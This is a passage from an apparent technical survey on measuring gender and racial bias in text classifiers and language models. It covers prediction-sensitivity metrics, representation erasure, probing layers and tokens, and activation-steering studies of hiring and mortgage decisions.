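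Some gaps also remained under individual instructions that the averages don't show. Under one instruction, edited Mistral favoured white candidates by 3.2 points, and under another, Gemma-3 12B's preference for women grew from 3.6 to 5.4 points. Each figure comes from 222 pairs, and 3.2 points is a net difference of only seven decisions, so chance may explain part of it.

Correlated information is a general problem when erasure is used to test whether a model uses an attribute. If years of experience differ between men and women in the data used to find the gender direction, removing that direction also changes the model's information about experience, so a changed decision does not prove that the model used gender. Editing an unrelated direction by the same amount would show how many decisions change just because the model's representations were disturbed.

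An unchanged decision is also inconclusive. Dividing by the standard deviations tilts the direction away from the difference between the group averages, so the averages can still differ along other directions after the edit. LEACE would prevent this. Even if the averages were equal, later layers could use any nonlinear pattern that remained.

### How sensitive a prediction is to gendered words

A third measure avoids both swapping and erasing. Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, calculate how quickly the output probabilities change when the input changes slightly:

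P = Σ_k Σ_i w_k × |∂f_k/∂x_i| × v_i

Here f_k is the probability of class k, and x_i is one of the numbers in the text's word vectors. The weights w_k set how much each class counts and are equal in the experiments. The weights v_i set how much each input number counts and should be large for words that carry gender information.

Krishna and colleagues chose v_i in two ways. One uses a list of gendered words. The other trains a second classifier, an attacker on the input, to predict gender from the same texts, and gives more weight to the words that influence it most. With these weights, a word raises P only if it reveals gender and affects the first classifier's prediction. The attacker can pick up words that a list of gendered terms would not include, such as "volleyball" in a dataset where it appears mostly in texts about women.

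They compared the measure with human judgements on 900 misclassified biographies and 900 misclassified online comments that a classifier had rated for toxicity. At least three crowdworkers saw each text with its predicted label and judged whether the prediction seemed biased. The table shows the correlations between the measure and the majority verdicts.

| Measure | Biographies | Comments |
|---|---|---|
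| Sensitivity, all words weighted equally | 0.206 | 0.117 |
| Change after swapping gendered words | 0.326 | 0.214 |
| Sensitivity, list of gendered words | 0.340 | 0.227 |
| Sensitivity, gender classifier | 0.397 | 0.358 |
| Sensitivity, gender classifier × word vectors | 0.441 | 0.374 |

The best version agreed with people better than the swap test did, but its correlation with their judgments was 0.441, which accounts for only 19% of the variation. The correlation fell to 0.259 when Krishna and colleagues trained the gender classifier on half as many texts about women.

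The crowdworkers also couldn't see why the classifier had made a mistake. If it labelled a woman with 25 years in data analytics as a nurse, they could tell that the error fitted a stereotype, but not whether her gender had caused it. The correlations therefore show how well each measure matches people's impression of bias. The swap test measures more directly whether gendered words change a prediction.

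The two can disagree because sensitivity measures only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a classifier turns a score of 5 into a probability of 99.3%, and replacing "she" with "he" lowers the score by 8. The probability drops to 4.7%. But the probability curve is almost flat at a score of 5, so extending its slope there over the full change of 8 would predict a drop of only 5 percentage points. A sensitivity test could rate this prediction as nearly independent of gender.

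Krishna and colleagues state that P is zero for any classifier with statistical parity, another name for demographic parity. But their proof takes parity to mean that the output stays the same when only the protected attribute changes, which is the condition a swap test checks. In their own example, a hiring formula uses education and hair length but not gender, and hair length averages 2 for men and 10 for women. The formula's direct sensitivity to gender is zero, yet it selects far more women, so it lacks statistical parity. They recommend also counting gender's indirect effect, by multiplying the sensitivity to hair length by the amount that hair length changes with gender.

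A value of P has no clear meaning on its own, so P is useful only for comparing models with the same inputs and classes. Computing P also requires gradients, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide, whereas a swap test needs only the model's answers.

### Which layer and which token

The sentiment and occupation classifiers had one hidden state per text and a final layer trained for the task. A prompted language model has no such layer. It scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, and the researcher compares two of those scores, such as those for "Yes" and "No". It also computes a vector for each token at each layer, so a 1,000-token résumé produces 48,000 vectors in a 48-layer model, and the model's leakage is undefined until the researcher chooses which of them to measure.

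Many studies use the last token before the answer, because the model computes its decision there. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, instead inserted the words "I think the gender of this user is", or the same words with "gender" replaced by age, race or socio-economic status. They then trained a linear attacker at each layer on the activations that followed. When users had stated their group, the attackers reached 100% accuracy within the first half of the layers in all three models.

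Neplenbroek and colleagues then applied these attackers to conversations in which users said nothing about themselves but mentioned stereotyped foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The models inferred demographics from these topics, especially gender and race. Sometimes the stereotype outweighed the gender a user had stated earlier. The inserted sentence makes results comparable between conversations, but it may also prompt the model to infer more than it had when giving advice. The results therefore show what a model can infer about a user, but not necessarily what it had already inferred.

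Language models can guess demographics from very little. *DAIQ* (2025) found that they attribute a gender to someone from the phrasing of a single question. Such guesses make leakage harder to interpret. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) points out that formal writing often correlates with older authors in natural data, so an attacker that seems to detect age may be detecting formality. Guesses based on phrasing also weaken swap tests, because changing the name doesn't change the writing style.

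Instead of choosing a location in advance, researchers can search for the one that matters to the decision. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, did this for two small models that judged invented university and job applicants. At every layer and at several tokens, they looked for a part of the hidden state that they could copy from one applicant to another with the same effect as swapping the names. If P projects a vector onto that part, applicant t receives race information from applicant s as follows:

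h′ = h_t − P h_t + P h_s

In the best locations, copying the information led to the same decision as changing the name in 74% to 85% of cases. Replacing the copied part of the hidden state with its average over many applicants reduced Gemma 2B's racial bias by 37% to 57%. However, this part had 500 of the hidden state's 2,048 dimensions, so it probably contained more than race. It also often stopped working when Nguyen and Tan reworded the prompt. The directions that Karvonen and Marks used in larger models transferred much better.

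Two studies from 2026 found that demographic information inside a model can affect decisions even when a swap test shows no gap. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) gave three models a version of the same résumé task. Names made no significant difference to hiring rates, but they shifted the hidden state along a direction that represents expertise. Pushing the hidden state further along this direction raised Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing it the other way lowered the rate to 24.8%. In Llama-3-8B, however, rejected candidates often scored higher on this direction than accepted ones, so a group's higher score did not necessarily help its members.

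Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested mortgage decisions by Gemma-3 12B on 1,500 pairs of applications. The model approved 27.3% of applications with white names and 27.1% of those with Black names, and its decisions differed within only 22 pairs. Yet the average difference between the hidden states for the two groups grew from layer to layer until shortly before the last layer. Adding a multiple of this difference to the middle-layer hidden states for approved applications with white names made the model reject almost all of them.

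The researchers call the hidden information "decision-relevant", but they multiplied the natural difference between racial groups' names by 40. By their measurements, that difference is about 1% of the size of the hidden state, so the push was about 40% of its size. The result shows how the model would respond to a racial signal stronger than any real name produces. As a control, they repeated the test with differences between names from the same racial group, which changed far fewer decisions. Those differences were also much smaller, so multiplying them by 40 gave a weaker push. A fairer control would scale both to the same length. A test of whether race affects actual applicants should use a push no larger than the difference a name makes, and at that size the swap test had already found almost no effect.
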